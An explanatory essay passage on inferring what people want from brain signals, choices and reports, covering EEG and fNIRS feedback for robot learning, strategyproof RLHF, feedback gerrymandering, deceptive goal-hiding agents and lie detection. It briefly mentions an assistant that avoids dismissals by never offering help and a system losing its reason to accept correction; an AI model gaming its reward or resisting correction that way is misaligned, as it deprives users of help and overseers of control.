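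In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) converted the same brain response into rewards to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and put it down at a marked place without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread.

1. Take two seconds of EEG from a person who has just watched a robot act.

2. Pass it to a decoder, which returns p(error), the probability that the person noticed an error.

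3. Set the reward to r = 1 − p(error). If the decoder is 90% sure that she saw an error, the robot gets 0.1. If it is 20% sure, the robot gets 0.8.

4. Multiply this reward by a weight, and combine it with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

5. Let the robot's learning algorithm adjust its behaviour to collect more of the total.

Step 4 is necessary because a robot that never moved might never provoke an error response and would then collect almost the full brain-based reward. The desktop assistant Coco had a similar problem, because it could avoid every dismissal by never offering help.

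The decoders were mostly between 70% and 90% accurate across the 12 people whose EEG Kim used. A robot can still learn from feedback this unreliable if it gets enough of it. Suppose a decoder scores each move 1 for good or 0 for bad, and is right 80% of the time for both good and bad moves. Good moves then average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so over many attempts the robot can tell them apart. The gap between the averages is 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy, so it shrinks to 0.4 at 70% accuracy and to zero at 50%.

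Late in training, robots with the brain-based reward succeeded in 39% of attempts. Robots rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded. Robots with a detailed reward that Kim designed by hand, based on how closely the arm followed an ideal path, succeeded in 54%. Kim describes the brain-based and hand-designed rewards as comparable, which is generous but defensible because the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.45 respectively. Giving the brain signal more weight improved the results, which were best at 0.7, the largest weight tested.

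However, Kim replayed EEG from an older public dataset, in which 12 people had watched a different robot do things they didn't expect, so nobody was reacting to the robot being trained. For the replayed signals to teach the simulated arm anything, the software presumably had to match error recordings to the arm's bad moves, so some rule must already have defined which moves were bad. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from labels as noisy as an EEG decoder's, but not that it can learn something from a person's brain signals that its programmers didn't already know.

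People watching a robot often prefer it to keep well clear of obstacles, even if the path is longer. Kim suggests that this preference explains why the brain-trained arm took less efficient paths than the arm with the hand-built reward (0.59 compared with 0.74). But the arm that never succeeded scored 0.60 on the same measure, and nobody asked the 12 people which path they would have preferred.

Noticing an error is also different from disapproving. In the dataset, the robot's errors violated people's expectations. Ruth may be startled but pleased when her assistant mutes her messages without warning, and she may hate its interruptions every evening at six even though they no longer surprise her. An estimator that treats surprise as disapproval would get both cases wrong, and unlike random noise, this kind of error doesn't average out.

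### Blood flow as feedback

An error-related potential lasts a fraction of a second. fNIRS is slower than EEG but tolerates movement better, and it might capture a more sustained judgment. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded blood flow behind the foreheads of 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm or a video game (Lunar Lander or Flappy Bird). The software sometimes performed well and was sometimes made to perform badly. The researchers then used decoders to classify its performance from the recordings, using either two levels (optimal or not) or three (optimal, suboptimal or worst-case).

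The decoder's main F1 scores, 67% for two levels and 46% for three, apply only to people whose data it was trained on.

| Who the decoder was tested on | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The one person it was trained on | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| People in a shared training set | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Someone new | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Someone new, after calibration | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
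| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoder did no better than chance on a new person. The researchers calculated that calibrating it with a fifth of that person's data raised scores by 17% for two levels and 41% for three. These gains are relative to a very low starting point, and the best two-level score after calibration was still only 0.57.

Even the higher scores may be somewhat inflated. Each test item was a window of five to seven seconds, and a new window began every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring windows together when they split the recordings into training and test sets, they would have tested the decoder on windows nearly identical to ones in its training data.

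The labels are a bigger problem for anyone interested in approval. They describe how well the software played compared with near-optimal play, not what the viewer thought of it. Participants described watching the two games as "boring", and someone who found Flappy Bird tedious might have been relieved when the bird crashed.

In July 2026 the same group used the decoded signal to train a robot. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used earlier recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered the robot arm, and compared three ways of feeding the signal to the learning algorithm. Adjusting the Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much reward an action will eventually lead to, helped most. Using the signal to decide which past experiences the robot should study more often helped a little. Adding the signal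 to the reward, as Kim had done, made almost no difference.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kim's comparison robot had almost nothing to learn from, whereas this one used a method designed to learn from failed attempts, so an extra reward had less to fix. When Santaniello and colleagues deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the gains from adjusting Q-values shrank, which is decent evidence that the signal produced them. But the decoder had been trained on the same group of people, so the study doesn't show whether the approach would work for a new user. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels might not reflect what participants really thought.

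### From brain activity to a mental state

Concluding from a brain recording that a person wants something depends on several inferences. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (Chandler, 2025) sets them out for methods such as fMRI and fNIRS.

1. The sensor detects a change in blood oxygen, after a good deal of processing. From this, the researcher infers that neurons in the area became more active. The two usually go together, but blood flow sometimes increases for other reasons.

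2. From the activity, the researcher infers a mental state, such as wanting a drink.

3. Often the mental state isn't the final point of interest either, and someone uses it to infer a past event or predict what the person will do.

Step 2, inferring a mental state from brain activity, is the most fragile. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. Experimenters usually put people into a mental state and see which parts of the brain respond, which gives P(activity | state). Decoding requires P(state | activity), which can be very different.

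Suppose, with invented figures, that a brain region is active in 80% of the moments when people want something, and that people want something in 20% of recorded moments. If the region is also active in 40% of the other moments, because it responds to surprise and effort too, then seeing it active raises the probability of wanting from 20% to only 33%. If it is active in just 5% of the other moments, the probability rises to 80%. The region responds to wanting equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often it is active when people don't want anything. An experiment that only studied wanting would not have measured that rate.

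Many brain regions respond to many other things as well. Chandler quotes the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, who says that some take part in "a wildly heterogeneous‐seeming array of activities". Reverse inference is safer with larger databases that cover many mental states, and when several kinds of recording are combined. Asking a narrower question also helps. Brain2Qwerty works as well as it does partly because the person is known to be typing and there are only 29 characters to choose from. Likewise, a decoder could probably tell whether Ruth prefers the beach or the mountains more accurately than it could tell what she wants out of everything in the world. But a decoder limited to those two options, like any estimator with a fixed list, would miss a desire that wasn't on the list.

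Chandler also discusses what neuroscientists call the group-to-individual problem. A pattern that holds on average across many people may not hold for a particular person. The fNIRS decoders, for example, failed on anyone new.

The desires that researchers can produce in a laboratory may not resemble those people have outside it. An experimenter can make volunteers thirsty and offer them water, but it is much harder to induce a desire to change careers, which may take years to develop, and to scan the person at the right time.

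*Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* distinguishes between inferring a general state or trait from brain data and decoding mental content. Brain data can correlate with tiredness or a risk of illness, for example, without revealing what the person is thinking. Decoding that content is harder. Most desires relevant to an assistant have content, so knowing that Ruth wants something strongly is of little use if the assistant can't tell whether it is supper, sleep or a new job.

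### Proposals to learn values from brain data

Despite these difficulties, several AI safety researchers have suggested using brain data to align AI systems. Long describes three proposals and credits most of them to conversations with Evan Hubinger. First, a model that learns by imitating people could imitate their brain signals as well as their sentences, in the hope that it would think more like them. Second, brain signals from people who judge a model's answers could provide richer feedback than a yes or no. Third, a system that infers what people value could use neural data to rule out some of the value functions that fit their behaviour.

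This last version is appealing because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In a case like their poker hand, a recording of the process behind Alice's call might show which of the two desires led her to make it.

In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) suggest dividing human values into drives shared by all mammals (such as play, fear and care), specifically human additions (such as gift giving), and what people have worked out by reflection over thousands of years. Starting with this outline would give an AI a better Bayesian prior, so it would need fewer examples to learn what a particular person values. They say a serious obstacle is that many findings in psychology and biology have not held up when other scientists repeated the experiments.

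*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the task as inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings together. It adds that an AI should not simply copy those reward functions, which is surely right, because an assistant can take account of Ruth's hunger without becoming hungry itself.

Long calls his ideas "very sketchy". One of his readers pointed out that a person can't easily rate her reactions on 15 scales at once, such as approval, disgust and amusement, but her brain may register all of them. However, some of the relevant brain structures are too deep for EEG and fNIRS to measure well, or at all. Another reader worried that some current designs would behave worse with more data, because a system that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to let her correct it, and it would lose that reason if it could predict her exactly.

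### The grounding problem

Training a decoder for approval or desire requires brain recordings labelled with what the person approved of or desired. Long calls this the need to "ground" the signals in actual sentiments.

Researchers can easily match brain activity to what it represents when they can see the thing represented. Scientific American describes how Andersen's team recorded from the parietal cortex of an implant user who was playing blackjack. Some neurons responded to the values of the cards, others tracked the running total of the hand, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. The team could work out what each group was doing because they could see the cards. This partly answers the objection that brain activity isn't labelled with what it represents, at least for cards, but researchers can't observe desires directly in the same way.

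The usual substitute is to ask people how they felt. The discussion under Long's post considers matching brain readings to these reports and to particular stimuli. But researchers wanted brain data partly because self-reports can be wrong, and a decoder calibrated on them learns to predict what people report, whether or not it is accurate.

Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions about what she wants while wearing an EEG cap, and 20 of her answers are wrong. A decoder that always detected her real desire would match only 80 of her answers. Anyone who chose the decoder that matched the most answers would therefore prefer one that predicted all 100, including the mistakes.

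The problem is less serious if her mistakes are random, because a decoder fitted to thousands of answers can average out occasional slips and may end up more accurate than any single answer. It can't correct for mistakes that follow a pattern. If Ruth says she wants to work late whenever she thinks her employer might read the answer, the decoder will learn to interpret her brain activity on those occasions as a wish to work late. The cocaine users who insisted they were sampling two buttons equally would have supplied labels showing no preference, and a decoder trained on those labels would have indicated none.

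Other sources of labels have their own weaknesses. If researchers use people's choices, the theorem applies again. If they create the desire themselves, for example by keeping volunteers thirsty, they know the correct label, but this works only for simple desires. Kim used an older experiment's definition of an error, and the fNIRS researchers assumed that viewers would judge a robot as a near-optimal program would. Each of these ways of choosing labels is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Brain data can add evidence about a person, but it cannot supply that assumption.

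A builder can at least check whether the brain data add anything, for example by having the decoder predict something that neither it nor the person knows yet, such as whether Ruth will still be glad in a month that she booked the holiday. If her words, behaviour and EEG together predict this better than her words and behaviour alone, the EEG has contributed information about more than her answers on the day. The later answer is also a self-report, but she will give it after the holiday and perhaps with less reason to please her employer. The builder should also compare the EEG with asking people to rate things from 1 to 10, which is much cheaper. Long considers it an open question whether brain signals would do better.

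## False reports and disguised behaviour

If Ruth's assistant worked only for her, she would have little reason to lie to it. Suppose she wants a week by the sea but tells it she wants a week in the mountains. It books the mountains, and she is worse off than if she had told the truth. The same is true of any system that understands its user correctly, tries to do what the user wants and serves no one else.

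Few systems are like that. Ruth may share the outcome with other people, as when one assistant controls the heating for a whole office, so she can gain by pulling the result towards what she wants. Her interests may also conflict with those of the system's operator. A booking site that learns she would pay anything for the last week of August may charge her more. Someone else may be watching, such as the employer who owns her computer. Or the truth may embarrass her. The system's designer needs to know which of these applies, because a fairer way of combining people's answers won't help someone who hides the truth because she is afraid of her manager.

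### Honest mistakes about oneself

People can lie about what they want only if they know what it is, and they are often wrong about their own minds, especially about why they do things. In a study from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

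The shoppers knew which pair they had picked but were wrong about what caused their choice, so this evidence is more worrying for a system that asks people for their motives than for one that asks which of two things they would like.

But even a simple choice may not reflect a settled desire. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who rate AI answers often have no opinion until someone asks for one. It cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people who answered the same political question months apart gave seemingly random answers. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". In 18.6% of cases in data used to train AI models, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful.

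That figure shows that inconsistent raters affect the verdicts, but not that removing them makes the verdicts more accurate. A rater who wavers may be weighing real considerations on both sides, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent answers still carry some information.

Honest answers also depend on what people believe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that showing people a single video about what an AI agent could do significantly changed which of its behaviours they said they preferred. People may also be sincerely wrong about what they would choose. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) concludes that hypothetical choices between gambles don't predict the choices people actually make.

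A builder can detect some of these problems by repeating a question later, in different words, or with the options in another order. This won't catch a careful liar, who gives the same false answer every time.

### The shared thermostat

Three people share an office and want it at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. Each reports a preferred temperature to the heating system, which sets the room to the mean. If all three report honestly, the room is set to 21. The third person can raise it to 25 by reporting 37, and the first can then bring it down to 18 by reporting −3.

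| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 20, 25 (all honest) | 21 | 20 |
| 18, 20, 37 (the third person lies) | 25 | 20 |
| −3, 20, 37 (the first person lies too) | 18 | 20 |

If the system uses the median, the middle report, neither lie changes the temperature. The third person could move the median only by reporting something below 20, which would make the room colder, and the first only by reporting something above 20, which would make it warmer. The second already has the temperature he wants. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by misreporting what they want.

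A false report can distort the mean even if the system rejects absurd ones. If the system accepts only temperatures from 10 to 30, the third person can still report 30 and raise the mean to 22.7.

Using the median gives people no reason to lie here because each person has one ideal temperature and likes the room less the further it gets from that ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Someone who was happy at 18 or 25 but hated 21 might have a reason to lie.

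The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. The room stays at 20 even if the third person has a circulation problem and is in pain below 24 degrees, while the other two would barely notice the difference. A system that responds to strength of feeling could help her, but it would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

### Training a model on several people's feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the same problem in a more complicated form. Labellers compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to train one model that everyone shares. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) likens a lying labeller to a customer who misstates his location so that a new facility will open closer to him.

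*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two methods designed for labellers with different preferences are open to this kind of manipulation. One example has two labellers. Suppose Ruth cares only about brevity and Tom only about friendliness. The model can give answer A, which scores ½ for each quality, or answer B, which scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for friendliness.

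A is worth ½ to Ruth and ½ to Tom, a total of 1, while B is worth ¾ to Ruth and nothing to Tom. If both report honestly, an algorithm that maximises the total chooses A. But Ruth can label the examples as if she disliked friendliness as much as Tom likes it. Their reports on friendliness then cancel out, and only brevity counts. The algorithm chooses B, which raises Ruth's benefit from ½ to ¾ and leaves Tom with nothing.

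The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which one strategic labeller reduces the total benefit from almost the maximum to almost zero. This labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The case is a worst case and doesn't show how often real labellers behave this way.

#### Why honesty is expensive

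A training method that never rewards labellers for lying can still do badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any such method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the total benefit that the best policy would provide, where k is the number of labellers.

The proof uses a theorem about voting. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, but a third option changes this. Suppose nine colleagues vote on where to go for an office trip. Four want the beach, three want the mountains, and two want a city but prefer the mountains to the beach. If everyone votes honestly, the beach wins with four votes, but if the two who want a city vote for the mountains instead, the mountains win with five.

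In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings has at least one of three defects: some voter can sometimes gain by lying, one particular voter always decides the result, or no more than two options can ever win. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem as follows.

1. Take any election and turn it into a training problem. The voters become labellers, the candidates become actions the model could take, and the rankings become rewards.

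2. Run the supposedly strategyproof training method, and treat the action it chooses as the winner. This makes the training method a voting rule. If no labeller can gain by lying to the method, no voter can gain by lying under the rule.

3. By the theorem, the method must then either obey one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two actions.

4. Find a case in which each of these goes badly. If the method can choose only between two fixed actions, both may be almost worthless to everyone. If it obeys one of ten labellers, suppose that she values action A at 1 and action B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method chooses A, for a total of 1. B would have given a total of 9.99, about ten times as much.

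The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat because single-peaked preferences rule out many of the rankings that the theorem allows. Kleine Buening and colleagues also restrict the problem to get a better result for AI training.

#### A median for AI training

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs method first uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate, with a margin of error, how much weight that person puts on each feature of an answer, such as brevity. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

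A labeller can still gain slightly by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The most a labeller can gain is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve the limit. κ is smaller when the comparisons cover more of what the model might do.

The guarantee depends on some strong assumptions. Each person's reward has to be a weighted sum of features the algorithm already knows, and the developer has to be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. The developer couldn't do that in the example with Ruth and Tom, where the briefest answer was also the least friendly. When features trade off, a labeller might lie about one to get more of another.

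The method approaches the best possible policy as the number of labellers grows, provided the number of comparisons per labeller also grows fast enough. The proof relies on the median weight being close to the average weight in a large group. A small group with very strong feelings, like the person in pain below 24 degrees, could make the median and average differ substantially.

#### Counting votes instead of strength

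*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that are exactly strategyproof, again assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The model settles each question by a vote that counts which of two answers people prefer but not how strongly, so people gain nothing by exaggerating. In one version, the model picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. A single model can achieve the same average result, or come arbitrarily close, by varying its answers in the right proportions.

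They also found that ordinary training on pooled feedback approaches such a vote when each labeller always gives the same answer to the same comparison. This is consistent with the result about Ruth and Tom, where exaggeration works because the algorithm estimates how strongly each person feels and maximises the total.

A developer who pools votes to pick the best of many answers may also bring back the incentive to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this kind of training to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Under that rule, a voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. The paper warns that labellers start to behave strategically once they understand how the system combines their answers.

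Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that picking a person at random, which ignores how strongly people feel, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy if a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They then tested this method on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four because that pattern of preferences did not occur. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers would have been worse off than with a model that chose at random.

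#### When everyone is honest

Strategyproof methods protect against manipulation by the people who answer questions, but not by whoever assigns the questions. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, November 2026) tested how far an organiser could steer a model by choosing who judges what. For example, if Alice tends to be strict about health advice and Bob about politics, giving Alice the health questions and Bob the political ones will produce a stricter model, even though both answer honestly and their workloads stay the same.

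The researchers used existing judgments by 104 people on whether chatbot answers were safe. The organiser could see each person's past judgments but not the ones about to be collected. In one split of the data, the share of new answers that the trained model called unsafe rose from 16% to 72%. In three other tests, the estimated rise was between 5 and 9 percentage points, and one of these results was compatible with no effect. The 72% is therefore extreme, but the method works without dishonest labellers and leaves the usual participation counts unchanged. In a separate task on rating road hazards, using a rule that ignored past judgments to make some of the assignments reduced the organiser's influence.

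### Two ways to elicit honest answers

Suppose Ruth's employer wants to know how many of its staff would like to leave. The problem now is getting honest answers rather than combining them, because the staff are afraid of what will happen if they say yes.

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects each person's privacy by making the answers partly random. In a common version, everyone privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. If Ruth says "yes" when asked whether she wants to leave, her manager can't tell whether she means it or just got heads.

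The employer can still work out the share p of staff who want to leave, because the share who say "yes" should be 0.5 + 0.5p. If 60% say "yes", p is 20%. By Bayes' rule, Ruth's "yes" raises the probability that she wants to leave from 20% to only 33%.

The method requires that nobody else can see the coin toss and that people understand and trust the procedure. Some may say "no" even after getting heads, because they don't want to be on record as saying "yes", and the estimate will then be too low. The employer in this example would also have to ask six times as many staff to get an estimate as precise as honest direct answers would give. The method is almost useless to an assistant for finding out what Ruth in particular desires, because it works by hiding what each person desires.

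The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, pays people for answers that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the methods that can elicit honest subjective answers that nobody can check against the facts. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted.

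Suppose 30% of the staff say they want to leave, but the typical prediction was 15%. That answer scores the logarithm of 0.30/0.15, which is 0.69. The other 70% say they want to stay, but the typical prediction was 85%, so their answer scores the logarithm of 0.70/0.85, which is −0.19.

Rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted encourages honesty, because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. If Ruth wants to leave, she will expect the wish to be more common than her contented colleagues do. She should therefore think that her true answer is the one most likely to be more common than the group predicts.

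The argument holds only if there are many respondents, if they start with the same assumptions about the group and update them rationally, and if the others answer honestly. The last condition makes the truth serum weaker than a strategyproof method, under which honesty is best whatever other people do. The payment also has to outweigh any reason to lie. A few pounds won't persuade Ruth to admit she wants to leave if she thinks she could lose her job for saying so, so an employer would do better to start by making the survey anonymous.

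Neither method corrects an honest mistake. If Ruth wrongly believes that she wants to leave, both will faithfully record what she believes.

### Clicks meant for the algorithm

People change their behaviour when they know a system is learning from it, so a builder who distrusts what people say cannot simply rely on what they do instead.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a music player they built (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They recruited 750 people and analysed the results for 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group received no such information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone.

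People who thought that the algorithm gave likes the most weight liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought that it gave listening time the most weight. The songs came from the same pool, so the difference came from their beliefs about the algorithm.

The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest, skipped more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm what they liked.

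The participants may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which might explain why they used the like button more after hearing that it mattered. It is a poorer explanation for why promising people recommendations had an effect, since that message didn't mention any button. People who heard only about listening time also gave three fewer likes and dislikes than people who received no information, although nobody had asked them to stop.

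In a survey afterwards, one participant said they had given a thumbs-up during the experiment to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar songs. Another said that on real platforms they avoided liking some songs they enjoyed, so that their feed would not fill up with similar ones. About 47% of the answers described such behaviour on real platforms, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied widely between them.

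People have little reason to mislead a system that serves only them, unless they expect it to overreact to their choices. Suppose Ruth would enjoy a video of a beach, and watching it is worth 1 to her. She also believes that if she watches it, the next ten videos will all be of beaches, worth 0.2 each, instead of a mixture worth 0.5 each. Watching would therefore reduce the value of those videos to her by 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3, which is more than the 1 she would gain, so she scrolls past. An estimator that treats each click as a response to that video alone will wrongly infer that she doesn't like beaches.

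An estimator therefore has to model what its users believe about it. Cen and colleagues point out that data collected under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another, and that a new algorithm could get more likes because people are working harder to correct it. Separate buttons for "I enjoyed this" and "show me more like this" could reduce the problem, because people wouldn't have to use one signal for both.

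### Plans that hide a goal

Ruth can also disguise her behaviour to keep an observer from finding out what she wants. Deception researchers distinguish hiding the truth from showing something false. Both can defeat inverse planning, which normally assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, built software agents that hide their destination. One kind uses ambiguity. At each step, it takes whichever move toward its real goal leaves an observer most uncertain about that goal, as measured by entropy. Its aim is the opposite of that of the kitchen robot BALI, which asked questions to reduce its own uncertainty about a cook's goal.

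Suppose Ruth wants to leave early without her manager noticing. The aisles in her office form a grid, and the far wall is six steps ahead of her. The kitchen is against that wall, three steps to her right, and the lift is against it, three steps to her left. If she turns left first, an observer who assumes β = 1 will be 88% sure after one step that she is going to the lift. If she walks straight ahead first, she stays equally far from both, and the observer is still at 50% after six steps. Both routes to the lift take nine steps, so hiding her goal doesn't make her walk longer.

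It does fail once she turns left at the wall, because she is then moving towards the lift and away from the kitchen. Planning researchers use the term "last deceptive point" for the final moment when some other goal still looks at least as likely as the real one. Every route has one, even if it is the starting point. An agent can postpone it by making a detour, but it eventually has to take the steps that reach its goal, and those steps make less and less sense for any other goal. Near the goal, further deception is usually not worth it.

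The second kind of agent makes moves that don't seem sensible for any of the possible goals. This hides the true goal better. When the agents were honest, a software observer gave the true goal a probability that was, on average over the route, 24 percentage points higher than that of the most likely false one. The gap was 16 points with the ambiguous agent and only 1 point with the most irrational agent. But some of the irrational routes were more than four times as long as the direct one.

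The researchers also asked 69 people to guess the agents' destinations, and these people knew that an agent might be hiding its destination. They generally guessed worse when the agent was deceptive, though not in every condition. A quarter of the way along the route, their guesses were close to chance even when the agent was honest, so it is hard to tell how much of the early confusion came from the deception.

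#### Hiding a preference that lasts

A goal such as reaching the lift lasts for one journey, but a preference affects many choices, so an observer can collect far more evidence about it. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies agents that try to keep their whole reward function private. One of its examples is a team of forest rangers whose patrols could show poachers where the animals are.

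An earlier method made the agent's actions as random as possible while guaranteeing a minimum reward. Chirra and colleagues proved that this still reveals the agent's order of preference to an observer who sees enough of its behaviour. The agent still chooses better actions more often, as noisy rationality assumes, so in effect the method only lowers β. Suppose Ruth wants to hide that she likes salad, so she eats it on 50% of days, soup on 30% and pasta on 20%. Anyone who counts her lunches can still rank the three by preference. In simulations, an observer who saw just ten runs could infer rewards good enough to plan almost as well as the agent.

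Their own method produces false signs by giving the agent an "anti-reward" for doing things that someone with its real preferences would avoid, while still guaranteeing a minimum of real reward. For example, Ruth might eat salad three days a week and pasta, which she dislikes, on the other two. An observer would probably conclude that she likes both. She could eat pasta less often if she accepted less privacy.

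The false signs misled observers much better than randomising did. They also worked against observers who knew about the deception and used one of two simple strategies. In both, the observer sorted the places an agent visited into groups, then assumed that one group showed its real preferences. A more sophisticated observer might do better. The false signs had only a small advantage over another method, which adds noise while the agent is learning. In one test environment, the correlation between the rewards the observer inferred and the real ones was 0.03 for the best version of the false signs and 0.09 for the noise. A second version of the false signs did worse than the noise in all three environments compared.

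These were software agents that could calculate exactly which false signs to give, and people are unlikely to be so thorough. One of Cen's participants described giving likes to videos they disliked and dislikes to ones they enjoyed, to be "purposefully unpredictable". By Chirra's reasoning, the false likes probably protected that person better than being unpredictable did.

#### What an observer can do about it

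An observer can allow for disguise by including it among the possible explanations for a person's behaviour. In the earlier example of a straight corridor with the kitchen at one end and the lift at the other, two steps towards the kitchen would normally make the observer 98% sure that Ruth is going there. If one person in five hides her goal by first walking as if she wanted the opposite one, this falls to 79%. Further steps in the same direction can never raise it above 80%, because a good enough disguise looks exactly like walking towards one's real goal.

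This protects the observer from being confidently wrong, but it makes the estimate less certain for the four people in five who aren't hiding anything. The 69 people who had been warned about deception similarly tended to suspect false destinations early in the route, even when the agent was honest. A builder should therefore base the assumed rate of disguise on how much people have to gain by it, so the rate should be close to zero for someone fetching supper.

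Waiting helps an observer see through a disguise when the goal requires reaching a particular place. If Ruth walks towards the kitchen to hide that she wants to leave, she has to turn round before she can go. But some desires never require behaviour that reveals them. If she wants a different job but has decided she can't afford to leave hers, she can behave like a contented employee for years.

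## Detecting lies and weighing a person's word against other signals

If Ruth's employer asks whether she wants to leave and she says no, her behaviour at work may never contradict her. Her employer might therefore try to judge from the answer itself whether she is lying. A 2006 review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people making such judgements were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People tend to assume that others are telling the truth.

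### Polygraphs and brain scans

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions. The examiner compares the person's reactions to the relevant questions with their reactions to other questions. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that polygraphs could distinguish lies about a specific event from the truth much better than chance, but were too inaccurate for screening employees. Honest people can be nervous too, and liars can learn to interfere with the comparison. In an experiment Charles Honts and colleagues published in 1994, people who had committed a mock crime spent half an hour or less learning to bite their tongue, press their toes against the floor or count backwards at the right moments, and about half of them beat the test.

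Brain scans have a similar weakness. In a small 2011 study, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used fMRI to identify people who were hiding that they recognised a date. Accuracy was 100% until participants learned to make tiny finger and toe movements when they saw other dates, which cut it to 33%. The fMRI language decoder also failed when people silently named animals. Recognising a date is probably much easier to detect than wanting to leave a job.

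### How accurate lie-detection software is

Software can look for signs of lying in what people say or write, without any sensors attached to them. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on programs that classify written or transcribed statements as true or false. It covers 289 reports and 6,136 models. The 3,653 models whose accuracy it pooled were right 74.4% of the time on average, after an adjustment for datasets with unequal numbers of truths and lies.

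Methods without machine learning do about as well. People who score statements by hand, for features such as sensory detail, reach about 70% accuracy. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Loconte and colleagues conclude that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70 to 75%, which current research practice is unlikely to raise.

They attribute the ceiling to the data more than to the models. Only 12% of the reports used statements that someone could check against the facts. In 38%, researchers told participants to lie or be truthful but couldn't verify what they said, and people who are told to lie often borrow from real memories. In another 26%, researchers inferred who was lying from something else, such as a court's verdict or an observer's impression. More advanced models made little difference. Language models trained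 specifically to detect lies were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical models, and large language models working from a prompt were 1.2 points less accurate.

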